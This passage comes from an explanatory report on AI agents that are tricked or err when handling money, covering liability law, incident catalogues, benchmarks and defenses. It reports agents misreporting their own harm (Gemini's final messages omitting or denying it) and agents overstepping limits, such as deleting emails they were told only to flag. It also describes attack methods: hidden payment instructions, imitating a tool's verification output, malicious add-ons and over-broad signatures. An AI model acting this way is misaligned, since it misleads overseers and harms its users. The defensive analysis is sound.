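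The other protection is for people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse these victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost equally. Consumers, small charities and very small businesses qualify, so the bakery might qualify too. However, the rules define the scam as manipulating, deceiving or persuading *a consumer* into transferring money. If the hidden text worked only on the agent, the bank can reply that nobody deceived its customer. The reimbursement rules have no equivalent of section 2(5), so the argument that a machine has no mind to deceive, which once protected people who cheated machines, would now count against their victims.

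The bakery's owner can reasonably argue that the fraudster deceived the owner too, because the owner told the agent to pay the week's invoices believing they were all genuine. This argument works for a fake invoice but not for an instruction on a web page that the owner never knew about. The owner would be in a stronger position after approving the payment on a phone, even carelessly, because then the fraudster would clearly have deceived a person, and only gross negligence would normally defeat the claim.

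A customer might also rely on the law about human agents. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has to carry out a customer's own clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. The court treated instructions differently when they come from an agent who lacks authority. A bank with good reason to suspect this should make inquiries before paying. An AI system can't legally be an agent, because it isn't a legal person. But an owner who asks for the bakery's invoices to be paid hasn't agreed to pay a thief, whether a bookkeeper or a program sends the money.

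Better records would make these disputes easier to settle. If banks and customers registered payees and limits in advance, as the 2026 proposal for verifiable agent insurance recommends, it would be hard to argue that the customer had authorized a payment outside them. The customer would still bear the risk of a bad payment within the limits, unless an insurer had agreed to cover it.

### The company that made the model

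The model's developer is often best able to make the model harder to trick, but is the least likely to pay for the loss. The customer usually has no contract with the developer. The deployer has one, but its terms commonly disclaim responsibility for the model's output and cap damages at roughly what the deployer has paid. The deployer would also find it hard to prove that the developer was careless, because every developer publicly admits that it can't fully fix this weakness. This would be especially hard if the deployer had connected the model to a bank account without a spending limit.

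A new European Product Liability Directive will soon make some claims easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also can't reduce its liability by showing that an outsider contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting the defect in an attack.

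The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Under the directive, a person hurt by a household robot that obeyed a planted sign could claim from the manufacturer, but a bakery owner whose agent had paid a thief could not.

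## How often it happens, and how current models do

Nobody knows how often thieves trick AI agents. The nearest substitutes for that figure are catalogues of reported incidents, and two from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the Agent Incident Registry, attacks and misuse account for slightly more than half of the events in which an AI agent did real harm. In ROGUE-AI, whose makers also recreate the incidents they collect, 62 of the 72 events with real-world harm had no attacker.

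### What the two catalogues contain

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action itself. That count excludes ordinary self-driving cars and cases where a person acted on a chatbot's answer. Somebody was actually harmed in 81 of the 336, or 24 percent.

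It would be a mistake to read this as a 24 percent risk. The registry's figures, added up by the way each event became public, look like this:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, misuse or campaign seen in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

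Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records but only 3 of the 81 harmful ones. One of the three appears to be the Cline case, since the entry describes someone using an exposed release token to publish an unauthorized package. Researchers usually try to report a flaw before anyone gets hurt, so the harmful share falls as they publish more. One security research site supplied 75 of the records, none of them harmful. Excluding that site raises the harmful share to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

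The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Fully autonomous systems did harm in 54 percent of their records and simple assistants in 8 percent. This gap is weak evidence against autonomy, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, assistants did harm in 6 of 7 and autonomous systems in 30 of 33, so the difference nearly disappears.

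Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that they work for a company that sells security products for agents. But they are careful about what their numbers mean, and the registry's public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 were cases of real-world harm, 89 were attacks researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 were campaigns described in threat reports.

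Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. The most common cause of those 72 incidents was acting on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or folder (23 incidents). The second most common was taking a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm (21). For example, an assistant running on OpenClaw was told to suggest deletions without making them, but it lost track of that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

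### Rules and labels

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so the espionage campaign Anthropic described wouldn't qualify. The registry's first row includes misuse, so a campaign like that can count there. ROGUE-AI also counts its 10 campaigns from threat reports separately from the 72 harmful incidents, and it starts three years later than the registry. ROGUE-AI's figures are the better guide to how often agents harm people when their owners mean well, but they leave out cases where users lie to their own AI systems to trick them into causing harm.

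The labels are another source of uncertainty. Two language models read a summary of each ROGUE-AI report and chose the single root cause closest to the agent's decision. A third model settled disagreements. When Wang and colleagues had the third model relabel the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Even if the other six were all attacks mislabeled the first time, attackers would account for only 16 of the 72 incidents. The count of two prompt injections is less certain, because the models agreed on the root cause in only 55 incidents.

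The best-known cases show that the count of prompt injections depends on how incidents are classified. Wang and colleagues classify Lobstar Wilde's transfer as a mistake over units, with no attacker. They describe the harm in the Grok theft as a privileged agent acting for an outsider, but don't give a root cause in their paper. By their definitions, the root cause should be "untrusted instruction", the cause behind prompt injection, because Bankr's agent followed text from an untrusted channel. The theft may therefore be one of the two prompt injections that did harm in the wild.

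The paper doesn't discuss the Instagram takeovers. They could count as "manipulation", because impostors persuaded the chatbot, or as "unchecked authority", because the chatbot changed accounts without the check that a human process would require. A labeler who accepted Meta's explanation that a bug in separate code was to blame might call the case a "platform flaw", which Wang and colleagues exclude, so their count could include this attack on thousands of people as a single incident or leave it out.

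Deception is even harder to find in another team's taxonomy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. It focuses on what users could see, stop and undo, so it has no category for agents being tricked. It lists the AIXBT break-in under "limited visibility" because nobody saw the queued instructions in time. A financial services firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone worded the request as routine administration, and the paper lists this under "no timely intervention". A Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks is an example of "behavioral drift". Its customers talked it into giving away goods and setting prices to zero until the business went broke.

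The vending agent is a clear but small example of persuasion in conversation. The export could be a serious case of manipulation, but the story is hard to check because the taxonomy doesn't name the firm.

### Why the catalogues give no rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out. Neither catalogue has one. The number of manipulation cases that become public depends roughly on four things:

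$$\text{public cases} \approx N \times P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{harm})$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks. A laboratory test can estimate the third factor, the chance of harm, for the attacks it includes. A catalogue of incidents shows only the product of all four factors, so ten public cases could mean that attackers rarely try, that attacks usually fail, or that victims rarely report them.

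*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests calculating incident rates as epidemiologists do, dividing the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use a system. It also corrects for bursts of media attention and for late reports, which can arrive months after an event. This could work reasonably well for a chatbot with published user numbers. For agents with access to money, someone would first have to find out how many there are and how much they are allowed to spend.

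Usage figures wouldn't reveal the incidents missing from a database, however. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an event and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize the AI's part in it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, about 6 percent would end up in the database.

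Harm is most likely to be reported when it is sudden and dramatic and its victims are well known and English-speaking. The hacking of the Obama White House account fits that description, though Meta disputes that its chatbot was involved. A false refund claim has almost none of these features.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, finds that databases that depend on the media miss unreported incidents and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. This bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably much the stronger effect.

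Even for recorded incidents, the count doesn't measure the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Sephora* page, which lists incidents that affected the retailer, has a single entry for the Instagram takeovers, dated 31 May 2026, about six weeks after the first hacks. The Agent Incident Registry also gives each campaign one record, however many victims it has. Takeovers affecting up to 20,225 Instagram users therefore count the same as an incident in which one developer lost a folder.

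### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

ROGUE-AI avoids the problem of the missing denominator by measuring only how often a model does harm once it is in the situation that an incident report describes. Wang and colleagues built 108 offline reconstructions of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that leaves out the cause blamed for the incident. For a prompt injection, the control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length. They ran each of five models three times in every version.

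Ordinary code then checked whether files had disappeared, money had moved or data had leaked. The agents' own reports would have been less reliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the blamed cause and in 1 of 549 without it. The effect is the difference between the two rates:

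$$\frac{64}{357} - \frac{1}{549} \approx 0.179 - 0.002 = 0.177$$

Adding the blamed cause therefore led to about 18 more harmful sessions per hundred. This is good evidence that the causes matter, but the figure averages very different situations. In longer runs with the same model, a malicious installer caused harm in 28 of 30 sessions, while the mistake over units blamed for Lobstar Wilde's transfer did not happen in any of 60 sessions.

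Across the five models, differences between the reconstructed incidents explain 75 percent of the variation in harm, and differences between models explain only 2 percent. A different selection of incidents could have produced a very different average, so the 18 percent average isn't the chance that an agent in real use will do harm.

Three runs are also very few for a single reconstruction. Suppose three of the six sessions end in harm, and all three are sessions with the cause rather than controls. If the cause made no difference, three harmful sessions would still fall that way by chance 1 time in 20. Wang and colleagues can get firmer results by combining the five models, because a typical reconstruction then has 15 sessions with the cause.

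### Which causes still work on current models

The table gives the percentage of sessions that ended in harm when the blamed cause was present.

| Model | Untrusted instruction | Untrusted component | Unchecked authority | Wrong target | All cases with no attacker | All cases with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7 | 49 | 32 | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9 | 73 | 43 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
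| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 62 | 29 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 | 62 | 44 | 21 | 31 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28 | 67 | 43 | 21 | 29 | 37 |

Models now resist many planted instructions. In 12 reconstructions of published prompt injection exploits against real products, the five models did harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This result somewhat overstates their resistance, because the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Some reconstructions also lacked details that the original attack needed, such as an interface that sends data to the attacker by automatically loading an image. Wang and colleagues later reran eight of the exploits, adding any missing details of this kind. Between zero and four of the eight worked, depending on the model.

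Untrusted components did far more damage. These are tools or software packages that were malicious from the start or that someone changed after the user approved them. A user might ask an agent to install an add-on that looks useful, and the agent follows the add-on author's setup steps. This counts as manipulation because the author planted false content to turn the agent against its user.

However, the rates of 49 to 73 percent are a poor measure of how gullible the models are, because some of the components do harm as soon as the agent uses them. In two reconstructions, a malicious mail server copies every message, so an agent fails if it sends any email. A careful human assistant would probably have failed those tests too.

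Wang and colleagues emphasize that incidents with no attacker caused more harm than prompt injection on all five models. This is correct, but the difference for DeepSeek's model is small, at 29 percent versus 28. When malicious components are included, cases with an attacker caused more harm on three of the five models. The results therefore support a claim about prompt injection better than one about manipulation in general.

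Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12 percent of sessions across 63 reconstructions. On the same 63, the other models' rates ranged from 15 to 35 percent. Another 30 reconstructions produced no usable results because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

### Retesting the two wallet transfers

None of the five main models repeated the Grok or Lobstar Wilde transfer, and only Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much weaker model from Meta, repeated both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two reports describe mistakes that current models no longer make.

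GPT-5.6-luna made no harmful transfers in 60 sessions, so its true rate of making them is unlikely to be above about 6 percent. This result is strong evidence about the mistake over units in the Lobstar Wilde case, but not about the memory failure that the bot's developer blames.

The Grok result is harder to interpret. Reports rarely include an agent's standing instructions, so Wang and colleagues take them from the product's documentation or use generic ones. If their version lacked Bankr's rule that posts from an account count as commands to its wallet, the newer models may have refused an order that Bankr's instructions required them to obey. Even a better model can't detect that the owner hasn't consented if its deployer has told it to treat the post as consent.

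### Dishonest sellers

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 newer models on a different kind of trick. The models were given small budgets and 80 tasks that involved buying financial data. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real transfers of USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Some sellers charged more than their listed price, asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, or delivered the wrong data.

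Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. Asking for a second payment worked best, succeeding in 52 of 108 encounters, while charging more than the list price worked in 60 of 343. Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Luna passed 2 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Astra passed all 26. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

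"At least once" is a strict standard over 80 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are among the nine because each accepted only one wrong delivery. But a perfect score doesn't prove that a model is safe. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it faced, and its true failure rate could still be nearly 3 percent. At that rate, an agent that dealt with thousands of dishonest sellers could lose money regularly.

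Some of the failures also cost the client very little. In one task, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a filing that the agent had already bought. Sonnet paid and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Refusing to pay twice is probably a good habit with larger sums, but here it cost the client $0.009 more than paying the first seller again. An agent that pays more than the listed price hasn't always been deceived either, since it may see the higher quote and fail to compare it with the list.

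Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, a payments company that also runs the gateway they used to test the models. The company has a commercial interest in agents that spend money and in customers who choose among them by measured performance. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in rank mean little, but the large gap between the best and worst models is unlikely to be due to chance.

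Safer models weren't always more expensive. GPT-6.1 Sol fell for no traps and cost about $0.26 per payment task, less than a fifth of the price of Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.07, and a business that runs millions of small transactions might well choose it for that reason.

### A small problem or an early one

These findings support two readings. The first is that manipulation accounts for a small part of the harm AI agents do, and that people worry about it too much because researchers like to demonstrate it. Agents can delete the wrong files without an attacker's help. Among the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI's pool, those with no attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59, and most of these were demonstrations.

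The second reading is that manipulation is rare so far because few agents control much money and victims seldom report it. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, compared with 10 for payment and trading agents and 5 for agents that deal with customers. A developer whose agent wipes a database can warn others and complain about the product, but a company whose agent was fooled by a customer has little reason to report it, since doing so would mostly reveal that the agent is easy to fool.

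ROGUE-AI has 62 harmful incidents with no attacker and 10 with one. The two kinds would actually be equally common if victims made accidents public about six times as often as attacks. That seems plausible for false refund claims. It is less plausible for large cryptocurrency thefts, which leave public records, and for prompt injection, because security companies are eager to publicize the victims they find.

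The first reading is probably right about the number of serious incidents so far, though a few attacks like the one on Instagram could account for many of the victims. But that reading is a poor basis for predictions. A careless agent is about as likely to make a mistake with $50 in its wallet as with $50,000, but a thief has much more reason to attack the agent with $50,000. If companies give agents larger budgets, attacks could therefore increase faster than accidents, even if each new model is somewhat harder to trick.

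## How such harm can be prevented

When a thief hides a payment order in an invoice, a company has two defenses. The language model may recognize the trick and not request the payment. If the model does request it, an authorization check, which is ordinary code between the model and the payment software, may block the transfer because the owner never approved that payee. The first defense depends mostly on how the developer trained the model, and the second on rules the deployer writes. Most published tests measure only the first. APort Vault, a benchmark released in September 2026, measured both on the same attacks.

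### A contest replayed on 14 models

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into paying someone it wasn't allowed to pay. The prizes totaled $6,500. Contestants made 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them during one week in March 2026. The bank had five levels, each with its own payment rules:

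| Level | Whom the agent could pay | Limit per payment | Runs with a payment request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three approved payees | $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One approved payee | $500, plus a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved payee | $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | Nobody | No payments allowed | 25.3% |

Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one set of runs, every payment the model requested went straight to the bank's software. In the other, a check first blocked any request that broke the level's rules. The replays used either the attacker's last message alone or the whole series of messages.

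The useful comparison is at levels 2 to 4, where the rules allow some payees and forbid others. With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18 percent, ended in a payment to a forbidden payee. With the check in place, none of 69,297 did. There were fewer runs with the check because some models didn't complete every replay with it. In the 68,970 cases run both ways, 105 ended in a forbidden payment without the check and none did with it. With the check, 25,370 runs still ended in a permitted payment, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.

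A few people caused most of the 140 failures, which came from only 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels. One session accounted for 67. At least 113 happened at Level 2, a practice level with no prize, and nearly all of those used the same trick. The attacker wrote a message that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying payees, so the model proceeded as if the payee had already passed. The trick worked on seven of the 14 models, including two of OpenAI's three, but on none of Anthropic's or Google's. Freysa's winner used a similar trick, misdescribing a tool. Imitating the tool's output did not work on the payee check, because that check looked up the payee and never read the conversation.

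### What the zero proves

A long run without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the data can't reasonably rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 69,297 runs, this limit is about 0.004 percent. But the runs aren't independent, because many replay one person's idea on different models. Uchibeke therefore prefers to count the 790 sessions, which raises the limit to 0.38 percent. Without a check, about 3 percent of sessions got a forbidden payment out of at least one model.

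The failure rate could be higher than 0.38 percent, because the check was tested only when a model requested a payment that broke the rules. It blocked 148 requests because the payee wasn't on the list, and another 39 for reasons such as an invalid amount or a missing code. Applied to the 148 requests, the same formula allows a failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

Statistics of this kind don't suit the check very well anyway, because a program that compares a payee with a list handles a given request the same way every time. Any failure comes from a bug rather than chance. The replay is good evidence that the code works on the requests these attackers produced, but much weaker evidence that it works on unusual requests none of them thought of. The check also had a perfect record at Level 5, but any working check would, because the rules there forbid every payment.

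Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed, ran and analyzed the test. This conflict of interest matters little for the main result, because others can recompute it from the published data and zero is the score any competent check should get. It matters more for what the test left out. Every message came from an attack, so nobody knows how often the check would block a payment that an honest owner wanted. The bank was also a simulation with one tool for moving money. A real company may have several, and a check on one would not cover the others.

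Uchibeke argues that deployers should keep the check even if they choose one of the five models, out of 14, that never paid a forbidden payee, partly because attacks that beat one model rarely beat the next. Even with the full conversations, only 73 of 2,809 attacks got a forbidden payment out of any model, and none worked on more than five. Changing models may therefore stop a known attack without giving much protection from new ones. The replay also used fixed messages, whereas a live attacker can read the agent's replies and adjust, so the 0.18 percent rate is probably too low for a determined thief, which strengthens the case for a check.

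This argument also requires the check to be ordinary code. Uchibeke had two other AI models read the records of the runs to identify forbidden payments that had gone through. One caught 99 percent of them, but the other caught only 64 percent. The models reviewed finished runs, not live ones, but a deployer who uses a second model as the check should expect similar errors.

### Payments that a correct check allows

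At Level 4, models requested a payment in about four runs out of five, but nearly all the requests named the approved payee, and the agent's instructions allowed such payments with the right documentation. With the check in place, 24,814 Level 4 runs ended in a payment, each prompted by a contestant trying to cheat the bank. These payments did no harm because the approved address apparently belonged to the bank itself. If the approved payee had been the fraudster, the check would have let the payments through.

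The bakery could easily end up in that position. A supplier on its approved list might bill twice for one delivery, or invoice for flour that never arrived. The payee and amount would be within the rules, and only someone who knew what the bakery had received could spot the fraud.

A cap doesn't detect such a payment either, but it limits the damage:

$$\text{largest loss} = \text{daily cap} \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

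With a cap of $500 a day, Bankr's current default, a thief who went unnoticed for ten days could take at most $5,000. The cap also limits losses from accidents, which outnumber attacks among the harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI.

An authorization check can fail because its rules are wrong or incomplete. Suppose the bakery's list contains suppliers' names but not their account numbers, and the agent takes the number from the latest invoice. A stranger could then send an invoice in the flour supplier's name with a different account number, and the payment would pass the check. Meta's assistant could start a password reset without a working rule about whose email address would receive the link. Adding an authorization check to such a system would not help until somebody wrote the missing rule.

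Good rules also get in the way of legitimate work. The bakery's agent couldn't pay a new supplier until the owner had added it to the list, and a cap low enough to limit a theft might also block the payment for a new oven. The check itself adds little delay. In an earlier test, Uchibeke's check took a median of 53 milliseconds, while typical runs in the replay took between 8 and 67 seconds.

### Signatures that permit more than they show

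Checks are harder to write for cryptocurrency, because approving a payment often means signing an authorization that someone else will use later. The details on the screen may all be correct while the signature permits much more than they show.

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, give the example of a person who tells an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 by Friday. The shop asks the agent's wallet to sign a "permit" that names the shop, $25 and Friday. A check that compared these details with the person's instructions would find nothing wrong. The trouble comes from how the permit works:

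1. Submitting it to the blockchain gives the shop an *allowance*, a standing right to take up to $25 from the wallet.
2. Friday is the deadline for submitting the permit. The allowance itself never expires.
3. The shop can send the $25 to any address.
4. A thief who steals the shop's key a month later can therefore send the money to a different account.

You and colleagues propose a stricter test. They consider every series of transfers that anyone holding the signature could cause, and accept the signature only if the buyer approved all of them:

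$$\text{what the signature makes possible} \subseteq \text{what the buyer approved}$$

A signature passes only if it fixes who receives the money, caps the total, and stops working when the buyer's approval ends. Permits of the kind in the coffee example cannot pass, whatever values the wallet puts in their fields.

The team generated 2,130 signed authorizations and ran programs that tried to abuse each one on local copies of the blockchain software. The programs succeeded with 1,680. Comparing the visible details and using a list of approved addresses would still have accepted 265 of these. Simulating the intended payment in advance, another common precaution, would have accepted 840, because it shows what happens when everybody behaves as expected. In one case, the program moved about $285 to an attacker's address 30 days after the buyer's approval had expired.

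The team's own checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the remaining 450. The same people wrote the checker and most of the attacks on it, so they could have missed the same thing twice. However, a separate program that generated its own attacks found no way to abuse anything Closure had accepted. The authorizations were also artificial, so 265 out of 1,680 doesn't indicate how often real shops request a dangerous signature. A wallet using Closure would refuse some common types of signature altogether, along with any contract missing from its list of trusted code, so some honest shops would lose sales.

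The check also depends on who supplies the details for comparison. In x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a go-between compares the signed payment with requirements that the merchant wrote. You et al. tested this on 780 bad authorizations. The go-between would have accepted 690 when a dishonest merchant had written the requirements to match the payment, compared with 120 when the requirements were based on the buyer's approval.

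A companion paper, *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), examined 26,653 real authorizations for payments in the dollar token USDC. In 98.7 percent of them, anyone who got hold of the signature could have submitted it. The risk is limited because this type of signature fixes the payee and the amount, so a thief who submitted one would only pay the right merchant. But the signature usually doesn't identify the order, so if two orders cost the same, the payment for one may pass as payment for the other.

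Adding a fingerprint of the order to the signature fixes this. A buyer may also want to control who can submit the payment, which often requires an intermediary contract. The version that You and colleagues built used 25 percent more of the blockchain's paid computing than a transfer that only the recipient could submit. The wallet's ordinary display would also name the intermediary instead of the shop, making the safer payment harder for a person to recognize.

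### Asking the user first

Many agents ask their users before doing anything risky, but people get tired of answering, and some approve everything. Letting users set rules in advance would help, because the agent would then only have to ask about actions the rules don't cover.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways for users to control an AI assistant's actions. In the study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and passed the others to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money,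 sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The statistical evidence that they differed from the first group is strong, but the evidence that they differed from the second is weaker after a correction for multiple comparisons.

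The rules did poorly because most of them left decisions to the participants during the day. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 actions went through because of an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but participants had chosen only 16 such rules. Their reluctance to choose "never" made sense, because a rule against all spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport that they had asked for.

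People with their own rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this gap arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. That can't explain why people with their own rules had a lower overall blocking rate, though, because that rate includes the actions they blocked in advance. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish whether it did.

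The experiment involved no attacker and no real money, so people had little reason to be careful. Some of the unrequested actions were also harmless. In the group that had to approve every action, 88 percent agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. But even this group let through 40 percent of the unrequested actions, although the descriptions were plain and nobody was trying to mislead them. That is worrying because a fraudster would choose a request that looked routine.

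Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, found that approval steps are unreliable when the agent can reach the channel used for approval.

### Limiting what outside text can influence

A different approach accepts that a model may believe what it reads, and limits what the outside text can change. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. At the bakery, it could work as follows when the owner asks the agent to pay the week's invoices:

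1. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program: find the invoices, read the payee and amount on each, and pay them.
2. A second model reads the invoices. It has no tools and can only fill in the values that the program needs.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before a payment, a rule looks at those origins. It might reject an account number taken from an email unless the number matches the bakery's own supplier records.

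Text hidden in an invoice could still make the second model report a wrong amount, but it couldn't add a new step such as forwarding the owner's email. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking. Their system completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it will be larger for some tasks. If the owner tells the agent to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks, the first model can't plan the work without knowing what the email contains. Somebody also has to write the rules about origins and keep them up to date. A false invoice from a real supplier would still satisfy those rules, because all its values come from the expected sources.

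A cruder limit is to avoid giving one agent certain abilities together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. A company might let one agent research suppliers on the web without access to company email, and let another read the email but not send anything.

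This is simple to explain and doesn't depend on how clever the model is, but it reduces usefulness the most. People want an assistant because it can read a message, look something up and reply. The bakery's agent has to read strangers' invoices and reach the bank account, so separating those abilities would leave the owner to make the payments. A designer could also easily overlook a way out, such as the false login request that bunq's assistant displayed.

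### Training models to resist planted text

Developers also try to make the model itself harder to fool. During training, they plant instructions in simulated web pages, emails and other material, and reward the model when it ignores them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an attacker program it used for testing still succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 when the model was using a web browser. The company called this a meaningful risk.

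That model is now a year old, and newer results depend heavily on the model and the attack. In ROGUE-AI's reconstructions, planted instructions led to harm in 0 to 28 percent of sessions. In APort Vault, half the models, including several released in 2026, fell for the imitation of a tool's output at least once. These tests use different attacks, so their percentages can't show a trend.

A low failure rate protects less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is

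$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a message once will probably resist a copy of it. But an attacker can easily vary the message, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

Training can still help where an authorization check can't. The bakery's agent can't use a simple rule to judge whether a customer's story about a missing cake is plausible, or whether a web page contains dangerous medical advice. A capable model can at least notice that something is odd and ask. For payments, it makes sense to use the check for everything a rule can express and rely on the model's judgment for the rest.

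A model trained to ignore instructions in email will sometimes ignore legitimate ones, because a colleague's real request can look just like a planted one. Filters that screen messages before the model sees them have the same problem. During the APort Vault replay, model providers' filters refused 582 runs, 538 of them with GPT-6 Astra. Blocking an attack is a success, but the test included no legitimate messages, so it didn't measure how often the filters block those by mistake.

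### What banks and card networks require

American banks are mostly trying to keep customers' agents from moving money. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, largely from unnamed sources, that Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks' guidelines require customers to log in themselves, so customers who give an agent their password are usually breaking the rules. Most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving toward it. With read-only access, a tricked agent could reveal a customer's balance but couldn't transfer money, though this also prevents agents from doing useful tasks such as paying bills.

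These rules are hard to enforce. One bank executive told Mills about struggling to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer had authorized the agent using their account. A bank that blocks agents too readily may lock out its own customers.

Card networks have taken a more welcoming approach: they approve agents and attach conditions to their payments. Companies have to complete Visa's approval process before they can handle real transactions through its system for agent purchases. The system uses purchase instructions that the consumer has approved, and substitute credentials in place of the card number. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lets merchants recognize approved agents cryptographically. Mastercard also lets only verified agents start transactions in its program, and its substitute credentials can carry limits on individual purchases. *Payment giants battle the fear factor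 in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared standard for identifying agents.

These steps should help against bots that pretend to be somebody's shopping assistant. They do much less against manipulation, because a tricked agent still has a valid identity. When Bankr's agent paid the thief, it was clear which agent had signed the transfer. Small developers may also find the approval process slow or expensive, and their customers will have fewer agents to choose from.

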